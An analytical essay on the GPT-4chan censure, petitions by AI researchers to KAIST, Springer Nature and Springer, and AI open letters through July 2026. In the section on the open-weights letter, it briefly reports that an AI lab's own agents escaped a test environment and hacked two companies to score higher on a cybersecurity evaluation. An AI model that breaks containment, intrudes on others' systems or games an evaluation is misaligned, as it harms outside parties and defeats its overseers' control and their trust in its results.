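This pattern suggests that Liang and Reich first collected signatures privately, largely from colleagues at Stanford and contacts in Montreal, and then opened the form to everybody. This is an inference, because the list does not record how anyone came to sign. Starting with people they knew would not have been improper, since most petitions begin that way. But it would make the most senior part of the list better evidence of opinion at two institutions than in the field as a whole.

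The signatories included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, one of the main contributors to its final report on GPT-2, and Papasavva and Zannettou, whose archive Kilcher had used. Kurenkov signed early, although he had ended his article by hoping that it would not lead to further criticism of Kilcher on Twitter. Oakden-Rayner, who had done more than anyone to get the model blocked, is not on the list, and neither is anyone who gave Hugging Face as an affiliation.

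### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher's main defence was that nobody had shown any harm. He repeatedly asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete example of harm, and he complained to Vice that his critics used the word "like a magic word". Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, answered that the harm was obviously foreseeable. Keyes said that if someone threw a stack of gas station cards over a prison wall, we wouldn't wait for the first parolee to start a fire before calling it stupid.

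Keyes is right that people should judge an experiment by what the experimenter could have known beforehand. But critics who say harm was foreseeable should give some idea of how likely and how bad it was, and they offered little of that. Cramer came closest. She gave the model four harmless tweets and got offensive replies to three, including a racial slur and a conspiracy theory about Jews and climate change. From this she estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are too few to support that estimate, and even an accurate count would not measure the posts' effect on readers. Roman Ring, a DeepMind engineer who later signed the statement, said it was "not impossible" that the model had pushed somebody over the edge, but he gave no idea of how likely that was.

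The person most visibly hurt in the affair was a critic, Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic and other hateful messages after her exchange with Kilcher. He condemned the messages. An informal norm needs someone to object first, and she seems to have suffered more for objecting than Kilcher did for running the bots, which may discourage other researchers from speaking up.

Kilcher also argued that bots and foul language were "completely expected on /pol/", and that his bots were milder than most of the people there. His critics replied that many of the forum's readers are teenagers, that none of them had agreed to take part, and that abuse adds up, which the researcher Anna Rogers compared to passive smoking. Kilcher's defence has some force, since visitors to /pol/ expect foul language. But users spent days arguing about whether a poster was a machine, so they evidently hadn't expected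 this bot, and his bots wrote a tenth of the forum's posts in a day, more than one person normally would.

Kilcher's third argument was that other public models could do the same thing. He said that GPT-2, GPT-J and lists of swear words were all freely available. This argument about marginal risk is better than the other two, because anybody with the skill to fine-tune GPT-J could have rebuilt the model from the public archive. He added that most websites require a login, that 4chan had eventually blocked him, and that the model was hard to use against a particular person.

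Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that a ready-made model saves work for a programmer who knows nothing about machine learning. Such programmers fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Kilcher granted that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant, and nobody measured it. Kurenkov also asserted that the 1,400 downloads were clearly not by academics doing research, but a download counter can't show who downloaded a file or why, and at least one person in the Hugging Face thread said they wanted the model for research.

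Kilcher's best argument was about the weights, which the statement had not criticized. It does not excuse the bots, because GPT-J's existence did not require him to run them.

He also had one positive reason for publishing the weights. GPT-4chan had scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions, and he wanted others to be able to reproduce the result. Vee accepted this as a legitimate contribution, since a test that rates such a model as unusually truthful must be flawed. Kurenkov was less impressed, because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so training on almost any unrelated text might raise the score by making a model forget some misconceptions.

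Even if Vee is right, Kilcher didn't need to give the weights to everybody. He offered the logs of his bots' conversations only to researchers who contacted him, and he could have handled the model the same way.

### One person, and no companies

Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but did not like the statement. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he said a letter condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and that there must be more civil ways to act.

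The objection is uncomfortable because hundreds of professionals, over a third of them employed by companies, had censured one man who made videos. The researchers who published the archive, the developers of large language models, and Hugging Face had also helped make GPT-4chan possible, and Vee asks whether they deserve censure too. Two of the researchers who published the archive had signed the statement. This was consistent, since the statement condemned only the deployment, but limiting it that way was convenient for everyone except Kilcher.

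Signing also carried little risk, since an engineer at Google can condemn a YouTuber without endangering their job. Vee recalls that Google had fired Timnit Gebru in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell. Anyone who remembered that would have good reason to be more careful about criticising an employer. If researchers censure only those who can't hurt them, censure will do little to deter developers at large companies.

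The best reply is that Kilcher's conduct was unusual, because he knew what the model would write, hid that a machine was writing it, and did this on a large scale as a joke. AI Business compares the case with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that 4chan users taught to post offensive messages. But Microsoft had not meant Tay to be offensive, and it apologised. Kilcher was also well known, and his channel influenced many people's views of AI research. He answered to no university or ethics board for this project, so public criticism was one of the few responses available.

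All this may justify criticising Kilcher, but one statement about one person can't show that researchers would treat a company the same way. A month earlier, Liang and colleagues had written about the companies that build large models and proposed a review board rather than a censure.

### What happened afterwards

Kilcher kept working in AI, so the censure clearly didn't shut him out of the field. His Hugging Face profile is still up, with the blocked model on it. It lists him as a member of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat assistant, and links him to a research paper from April 2023. By the end of August 2022 he had also uploaded something called "totally-harmless-model". The censure may still have harmed his career, because a lost invitation or job offer would leave no public trace.

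Kilcher did remain associated with the affair. The AI Incident Database's *Yannic Kilcher* page lists him as both developer and deployer in incident 259, and three years later JURIST's legal commentary *GPT-4chan and the Rule of Law* (2025) used the case to discuss the duties of developers and platforms.

The model also remained available elsewhere after Hugging Face blocked it indefinitely. Kilcher asked whether its page there could link to another download source, and Delangue guessed not, since that would defeat the purpose, but other people supplied the links. A company calling itself Cynthia Systems later announced in the same thread that it was making extra backups of controversial models. The instructions for text-generation-webui, a free program that runs language models, include a page called *GPT-4chan*, which explains that Hugging Face has shut the model down and offers two versions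 to download elsewhere. People could still get GPT-4chan in a few minutes, though they now had to look for it.

The block also did not become a general ban on models of this kind. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a developer announced two newer and larger models on Hugging Face, trained on 4chan posts mostly from 2023. The developer explained that talking to an AI version of 4chan was fun. The training data left out /pol/, but the developer did not indicate that this was out of respect for the earlier decision. Hugging Face has also hosted a model that another developer trained on /pol/ threads.

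Researchers have continued to use 4chan data, and some of the results support Liang and Reich's view that there can be good reasons to do so. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to a model's pretraining data. The resulting models initially produced more toxic output, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly inside the network, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. However, too much toxic data could make the models harder to steer.

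*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) instead had a language model rewrite /pol/ conversations to remove the abuse while keeping the facts. A small model trained on the cleaned text correctly answered 92% of factual questions drawn from the original posts. It also wrote more like a person, and another model asked to spot machine-written replies missed 31% of them, up from about 4% before the training.

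That second result is close to what Kilcher's bots had done, and it shows that cleaning up a model's language doesn't remove its ability to pass for human. The experiment tested this ability on another model, though, not on unsuspecting forum users. The censure doesn't deserve credit for that choice, since most researchers would never have thought of doing what Kilcher did.

### The five tests

Kilcher couldn't have looked up the rule he was accused of breaking, as Liang and Reich admitted. Afterwards, researchers could predict that secretly running hate-speech bots would bring public condemnation, but not what would happen if they only uploaded such a model's weights. Hugging Face's notice on the blocked page defined misuse as generating harmful content on websites that prohibit bots, but the notice applied only to GPT-4chan.

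Detection was easy because Kilcher made a video about what he had done. Without it, people on /pol/ would have known that a bot had visited them but not whose it was. Hugging Face had also known about the model in advance. Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, when its gating feature was not ready, and a staff member later wrote that the company should have asked him to wait. Hugging Face heard about a risky release in time to refuse it, but let it through because it had no rule for doing so. Delangue said that he would have tried to discourage the 4chan experiment if Kilcher had asked, so Kilcher and the company had apparently discussed the model but not the bots.

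Kilcher accepted Hugging Face's authority to decide whether to host the model. "This is your website," he told the company, and he said he was fine with its not doing so. The signatories had no comparable authority. Vee doubts that "the AI community" exists for them to speak for, and describes the statement as a couple of hundred people with credentials writing to thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who use free tools.

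Public disapproval had an obvious weakness as a sanction against Kilcher, who makes a living from attention. By the time Kurenkov wrote, the video had 143,000 views and was Kilcher's fifth most watched, although Kilcher had not run advertisements on it. Kurenkov observed that criticism does little good when its target expected or wanted controversy. Losing the Hugging Face download page was a more practical penalty, since Kilcher kept asking how to get it back. But it was mild, and it also affected the researchers who had asked him for the model.

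Reach was the hardest test to pass. Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber and not an academic, and The Verge, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, took this to be the core of his defence. In 2016 it took a large company to build a bot like Tay, but by 2022 one person could build something much more capable. Kilcher was still fairly easy to reach for someone outside academia, because he used his own name and wanted other researchers to take his results seriously. The 360 signatories did not address the user who copied the model to the Internet Archive, who went by "Aspie96".

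## Petitions addressed to a university, a journal and a publisher

The statement against GPT-4chan was not addressed to anyone with the power to act on it, but three earlier petitions were. In 2018 a group of professors asked a Korean university to rule out work on autonomous weapons, and thousands of researchers pledged to boycott a new subscription journal. In 2020 another large group asked the publisher Springer to drop a paper that claimed to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. None of these petitions concerned the release of a model, but they help show when a petition from researchers can make an institution act.

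### How a petition can be a threat

Some petitions only try to persuade or embarrass, while others threaten to withhold cooperation, as a strike does. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies labour bargaining theory to AI researchers. In that theory, a group has bargaining power if it can hurt the other side for failing to agree, and can avoid or withstand the harm to itself.

An addressee who cares only about costs should give way when

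C < p × L,

where C is the cost of doing what the petition asks, L is the loss if the signatories stop cooperating, and p is the probability that they really will. If agreeing would cost a university $100,000 and a boycott would cost it $1 million, the university should agree once it thinks a boycott is more than 10% likely.

If the signatories control nothing the addressee needs, L is zero and the threat has no force. The demand also has to be specific, because an addressee who can't tell what would end the boycott has no reason to do anything. And the signatories need to be able to tell whether the addressee complied, or they won't know when to end the boycott.

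### KAIST and the weapons laboratory

KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, opened a research centre on AI and defence in February 2018 with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Jun (2018) reported in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. The centre's four tasks were a command system, navigation for unmanned submarines, aviation training and object tracking.

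Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. In Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says that as far as he knew, neither got a reply. Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott.

In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), 57 professors working in 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signatories included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who were among the best-known researchers in the field. The press release that ended the boycott gives the number of signatories as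 56.

None of the 57 worked in South Korea, so they could carry out the threat without risking their jobs or funding, and doing so would hardly have affected most of them. KAIST stood to lose contact with much of the field's senior leadership.

The letter came out on 4 April, and KAIST responded within hours, the Taipei Times (2018) reported. Shin said he was "saddened" by the threat, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018). He denied any intention to develop lethal autonomous weapons and promised that KAIST would not do research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", which was the letter's wording. According to Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018), the signatories called off the boycott on 9 April.

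Walsh had been seeking clarity from KAIST since early March without success. When he asked again, with 56 colleagues and international press coverage, KAIST answered the same day, which is good evidence that the letter caused the statement. It's harder to tell whether the boycott threat or the bad publicity worked, because the letter brought both, days before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. KAIST gave in before losing any visitors, so it may have feared the publicity more than the boycott.

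There is much less evidence that the letter changed any research. The promise required no change if KAIST had never meant to build such weapons, and if it had meant to, nobody outside could check whether it stopped. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reported that the university would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. KAIST also removed the news of the centre's opening from its website.

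Walsh at first said KAIST's reply left some questions unanswered. He had been told the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. The centre's published list did have four items, including submarine navigation, but a self-steering submarine is an autonomous weapon only if it also decides when to fire.

The charge against KAIST had grown stronger as it was repeated. The press release that ended the boycott said the laboratory was reported to be developing weapons that would find and eliminate targets without human control. Jun had used those words to explain what AI arms are in general, not to describe the centre's projects. Walsh and his colleagues were right to ask for an explanation, but they relied on a newspaper article for their knowledge of what KAIST was doing.

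Russell called the assurance the best the signatories could hope for, short of KAIST repudiating the contract. He added that many of them wanted to monitor the university's work, though the agreement gave them no right to inspect anything.

KAIST did make some further gestures. By June it had set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak at a workshop, according to Jun (2018), in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*. It also went on working with Hanwha companies:

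- In August 2020 Hanwha Systems and KAIST's graduate school of AI agreed to do joint research, as Lee, in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*, reported.
- In July 2023 Hanwha Aerospace opened a centre at KAIST to develop self-driving technology for unmanned military vehicles, according to Kim (2023), in *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*.
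- In July 2025 KAIST was one of more than ten partners in a defence AI agreement described in Asia Economy's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*.

None of these projects clearly breaks the 2018 promise, which covered weapons without meaningful human control, not military AI in general. Walsh himself accepted that AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields. But the boycott did not end KAIST's work with Hanwha.

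Russell said he normally has misgivings about boycotts, and this one shows why. Jun said 25 KAIST researchers were taking part in the centre, but the boycott covered "any part of KAIST", which had 60 professors working in AI alone. A student in an unrelated laboratory could have lost a visit abroad because of a contract she had never heard of. Unfortunately, this breadth probably also made the threat effective, because a president can ignore a boycott of one small centre much more easily than a boycott of his whole university.

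### Nature Machine Intelligence

Later the same month, a much larger group petitioned against a journal planned by the publisher Springer Nature. *Nature Machine Intelligence* was due to launch in January 2019 and would charge readers for access, while most leading outlets in machine learning charged neither readers nor authors. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University coordinated the petition, which went online on 28 April 2018. According to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018), signatories pledged not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it.

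More than 2,500 people had signed by 9 May, according to Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018). In *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?*, Price (2018) cites *Science* magazine's count of about 3,000 signatories by 15 May, mostly academic computer scientists. That is more than 50 times the number who signed the KAIST letter.

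The journal launched on schedule and has done well. Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* gives it a 2026 score of 21.1, meaning its papers from the previous two years received about 21 citations each in the latest complete year. This score is not the official impact factor, though the method is similar. The median time from submission to acceptance is 255 days, so the journal evidently attracts authors without offering quick acceptance.

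The boycott failed to stop the journal, even though its signatories could withhold papers and reviews, partly because the journal could find authors and reviewers elsewhere. In a reply reprinted in The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018), the journal said it could "co-exist" with open-access outlets by connecting different fields and publishing interdisciplinary work. A biologist who uses machine learning may never have heard of the petition, and may have a strong reason to want the word *Nature* on her CV.

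Complying would also have been expensive. The petition objected to journals that charge authors as well as to those that charge readers, so Springer Nature would have had to run the journal without income from either. Times Higher Education noted that the company was then telling investors how it used its brand to charge premium prices. Complying would also have encouraged researchers in other fields to ask for the same thing.

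The best evidence on whether people keep such pledges comes from an earlier boycott of the publisher Elsevier, which nearly 16,000 academics had joined. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) checked the publication records of about 1,000 chemists and psychologists who had promised to avoid Elsevier's journals. Since signing, 23% had published in one anyway, 37% had published only elsewhere, and the remaining 40% had published nothing or could not be identified. Among those known to have published, 38% had broken the promise within about four years.

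The 38% may overstate how many signatories deliberately broke their promise. Many were only co-authors and may not have chosen the journal, and some may not have known that Elsevier owned it. But the figure may also be too low, because it leaves out papers that Elsevier's journals rejected and covers only four years of the signatories' careers. Heyman and colleagues compare the boycott to a social dilemma, in which each signatory does best by publishing anywhere while everyone else keeps the promise. A publisher that knew these figures could reasonably set p well below one.

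Machine learning researchers had successfully opposed a publisher before. In 2001 the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned to start a free one, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Techdirt notes that Dietterich was one of 40 people who signed that resignation statement. The old journal depended on work they were already doing, and they could withdraw it at once and take it to the new journal. The 3,000 who signed in 2018 were refusing to start work for a journal that didn't yet exist and whose plans didn't depend on them.

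The 2018 petition called the adoption of Springer Nature's journal as an outlet of record for machine learning a step backwards, and said that new free outlets would be welcome. It did not ask Springer Nature to cancel the journal. The signatories may have got much of what they wanted, since machine learning researchers still publish most of their important work at conferences that don't charge for access to papers. But they already did so before the petition, and the journal's success suggests that the petition made little difference.

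### Springer and the paper on criminal faces

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers had built software to predict from a photograph whether someone was likely to be a criminal. The university claimed the software had 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and said Springer would publish the research in a book series. The announcement drew immediate criticism online, and the university took it down.

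The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of researchers formed to oppose the paper, sent Springer's editors an open letter titled *Abolish the #TechToPrisonPipeline*, which more than 2,000 people eventually signed. The coalition argued that no such software could be free of racial bias, because arrest and conviction records reflect decisions by police and courts about whom to pursue. A model trained on those records learns to predict who gets arrested rather than who commits crimes.

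The letter demanded that Springer withdraw its publication offer and explain how it had evaluated the paper. It also demanded that Springer condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality and admit its part in encouraging such work. Finally, it asked all publishers to refuse similar studies in future.

Springer answered that it had never accepted the paper. The authors had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer was going to publish, and according to the company it had gone through peer review there. The dates matter here:

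| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May | Harrisburg University announces the paper, then removes the announcement |
| 16 June | The series editor decides to reject the paper, according to Springer |
| 22 June | Springer's official notice of rejection reaches the authors, according to Springer |
| About 22 June | The coalition's letter appears |

If these dates are right, the letter can't have caused the rejection, because the editor had decided about six days earlier. The authors could have contradicted a false date for the notice, but only Springer and its editor knew what had happened on 16 June. Springer also had a motive to present the rejection as its own scientific judgment, since it wouldn't want to appear to choose papers by petition. That motive justifies some caution, but it is only weak evidence that the company invented the date.

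The criticism in May is more likely to have influenced the decision. The reviewers and the editor had six weeks to see it, and they may have read the paper more closely because it had already embarrassed its authors' university. It is equally possible that the reviewers simply thought the paper was bad. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell.

The letter probably had some smaller effects. Publishers don't normally announce that they have rejected a paper, and Springer probably did so because 2,000 people thought it was about to publish this one. The publicity also alerted other publishers, who might otherwise have received the paper without knowing its history. But Springer's answer didn't explain how it had evaluated the paper or condemn the wider field. Springer met only the demand not to publish the paper, which it said it had already rejected.

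### Testing the mechanism

The three cases fit the bargaining account fairly well, although three cases chosen because they are well known can't prove it.

| | KAIST | *Nature Machine Intelligence* | Springer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signatories could withhold | Visits, hosting and joint research | Papers, reviews and editing | Nothing stated, though many could have refused to write or review |
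| What they asked for | One assurance from the president | No particular act | Rejection of one paper, a condemnation, and a ban by all publishers |
| Cost of compliance | A public statement | Subscription income, and a precedent | Nothing for the paper; much more for the rest |
| Whether outsiders could see it | The statement, yes; the research, no | Yes | The paper's fate, yes; the reasons, no |
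| What happened | Assurance within hours | The journal launched | Rejection, apparently before the letter |

The number of signatures is a poor predictor of the results. The KAIST letter had by far the fewest and is the only one of the three that clearly got what it asked for. The results depended on what the signatories could withhold and how easily the addressee could satisfy them.

Being easy to comply with is also a weakness, because a petition may succeed quickly when the signatories ask for something the addressee doesn't mind giving. KAIST could comply in an afternoon because the signatories asked for an assurance, not for the contract to end. According to the bargaining account, they would have had a harder time if they had demanded that KAIST close the centre, and Shin might have let the boycott go ahead.

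The KAIST letter does reasonably well on the five tests of enforceability. It stated a rule, though its meaning depended on how people understood "meaningful human control". A newspaper detected the supposed breach. Walsh and his co-signatories judged the case themselves, and KAIST in practice accepted this by answering them. The sanction was serious enough to get a reply. Reach was the weak point, because the boycott applied only to KAIST, and Hanwha could look for another university.

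### What carries over to model weights

A petition against releasing a model should in some ways be easier to enforce than the KAIST promise. Anyone can check whether a developer has put weights online, but nobody outside KAIST could see what its engineers were doing. A demand not to publish a file is also more precise than one about meaningful human control.

Timing makes it harder for a petition to stop a model's release. KAIST could give its assurance weeks after the centre opened and still satisfy everybody, but a developer who gives way after publishing the weights is too late. Organisers therefore have to know that a release is planned and petition before it happens. Most developers don't announce a release date in advance, as Connor Leahy did in 2019 for his copy of GPT-2.

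The signatories also need to have something the developer wants. University laboratories want collaborators, so a threat like the one against KAIST could work on them. Companies depend more on their staff. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to do AI work for the Pentagon, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes much of this kind of success to the shortage of people with the right skills, and warned in 2020 that the shortage might not last as universities trained more of them. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home has no staff to lose and probably no need to collaborate with the signatories.

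Perhaps the largest difference is how far researchers agree. By the time of the KAIST letter, thousands of AI and robotics researchers had already signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Russell said this broad agreement was why he thought the boycott was appropriate. Researchers have never agreed to that extent about releasing models. Dietterich said the journal boycott was meant to lower the barriers to research for scientists with few resources, and people make much the same argument for open weights. Some of the researchers most willing to boycott a journal for charging readers might therefore be especially reluctant to boycott a colleague who releases a model freely.

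## Mass letters on AI development, from the 2023 pause letter to July 2026

Most open letters about AI development contain no threat, unlike the one from professors who said they would stop working with KAIST. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit worried about risks to human survival, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed within two months. They did not threaten to withhold anything from laboratories that refused, but asked governments to impose a moratorium in that case.

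### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The paper is not peer reviewed, and about three quarters of the people contacted didn't answer, so the results may not hold for the other 50,000 signatories. But the early signatories were disproportionately important, because the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication, and their names gave the letter its credibility.

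Almost none of those who answered had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't believe any signatory expected one. Most did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

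They signed because of what they thought the letter would do. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names on it to attract public attention. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Once these leaders have said this, others risk less by agreeing. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."

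Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". An executive who wants to delay a product can point to the letter when investors complain. But this only helps people who already want to be careful. Perilli doubted that anyone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way. No leading laboratory announced a six-month pause. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down a little, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

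Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust each other to keep to one. A letter can help reduce this distrust if the companies' own staff sign it. Suppose a company would slow down if it were confident that its three main rivals would too. If it gives each rival an independent 70% chance of slowing down, the chance that all three do is 0.7³, or 34%. If a letter from the rivals' staff raises each estimate to 90%, the chance that all three do becomes 73%. But executives decide whether to slow down, and employees' signatures are only indirect evidence of what the executives will do.

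### What a signature means

Vardi's signature shows that he wanted the letter to have an effect, but not that he agreed with its demand. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand said that a signatory weighs up the text, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Still, everyone who answered Struckman and Kupiec thought AI companies were moving too fast, so it would be fair to cite the list as evidence of that concern, but not as evidence that 50,000 people supported a six-month pause.

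Readers also need to know that the people listed really signed. The pause letter had little verification at first, and false names appeared on it, including China's president, Xi Jinping. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was also listed but said he had not signed.

The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, was more careful with its May 2023 statement on extinction. It made signatories confirm their work email addresses, and its organisers decided whose names met their standard for publication. These checks slowed the publication of new names.

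The center also kept the text to a single sentence, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said people might object to small details in a longer statement (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Signing such a short statement implied agreement with all of it, but didn't commit anybody to a policy.

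Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed the extinction statement, which had no technical detail and did not call for a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also signed it, as TIME reported. Nobody from Meta signed. Elon Musk did not sign either, although he had been the only AI company leader to sign the pause letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a question-and-answer page.

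In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

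| Date | Statement | Request | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Treat the risk as a global priority | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A ban until it is safe and has public support | None |
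| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Government support for tools to slow AI development if necessary | Amodei |

Company leaders have signed when the text left them free to decide what to do. Meyer suspected in 2023 that the extinction statement's lack of detail was a big draw for people like Altman. But four statements are limited evidence, and the leaders may have refused the stronger ones for other reasons, such as thinking a ban was a bad idea.

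### The letter for open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share the company's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. The letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

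The signatories asked American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, except when it is unlawful. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that people can modify a model in ways that are hard to trace, but they thought a ban was the wrong response. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that outsiders can find and repair faults in a model they can examine.

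The argument about repairing faults comes from open-source software, and Seger and colleagues had disputed it in 2023. The argument about defenders is better. Defenders could get a capable model through a supplier without anyone publishing its weights, but the supplier might have to withdraw it, a risk they don't face with their own copy. Anthropic had just suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

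Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini he would welcome price pressure from Chinese ones. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which signed later, may have feared that the government would decide which models companies can offer. A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but Nvidia would probably have signed whether or not open weights were safe, so its signature is weak evidence that they are.

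It is a little more surprising that Hugging Face and Modal Labs signed the open-weights letter, Hugging Face from the start and Modal later. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least these two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the attack came from a laboratory's own agents, not from someone using a downloaded model, and Hugging Face earns its money by hosting such models.

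By 2 August, 235 organisations had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A day later, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gave the total as more than 270. Google, Amazon and OpenAI had joined, as had EleutherAI, whose model Kilcher fine-tuned to make GPT-4chan. Organisations' signatures are easier to verify than individuals', because a company will soon complain if its logo appears on a letter it never signed. However, a company's signature does not show how many of its employees agree with the letter.

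### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. After people pressed it to take a position, Amodei published a reply on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He was more concerned about authoritarian governments building better models than the United States does, and about people using models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted limits on chip exports to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and stronger safety testing for every model, open or closed.

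He also rejected two of the letter's arguments. He did not accept that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", or that broad access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Amodei was partly attacking a stronger claim than the signatories had made, since they wrote only that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models. They were less cautious about cyberattacks, and his doubt on that point is reasonable. Neither side measured whether attackers or defenders gain more. To settle this, researchers would have to find out how quickly defenders can fix the flaws a model finds, which is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe recommended in 2020. Amodei also had a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and cheap Chinese copies of their abilities would hurt it.

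If the government never bans Chinese open models, the letter will deserve only part of the credit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists he opposed a ban the day before the letter came out, and Amodei opposed one without signing. Forlini notes that by 28 July the administration was reportedly finishing a voluntary process for companies to submit their most advanced models before release. Officials may have preferred that to a ban even without the letter.

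### Pacing the Frontier

Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

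The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi admired this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because people could sign without agreeing on when a slowdown would be necessary or how bad the dangers were.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 entries, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic, the most conspicuous absentee from the open-weights letter, thus supplied almost half of the signatures on this one.

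| | Open-weights letter | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
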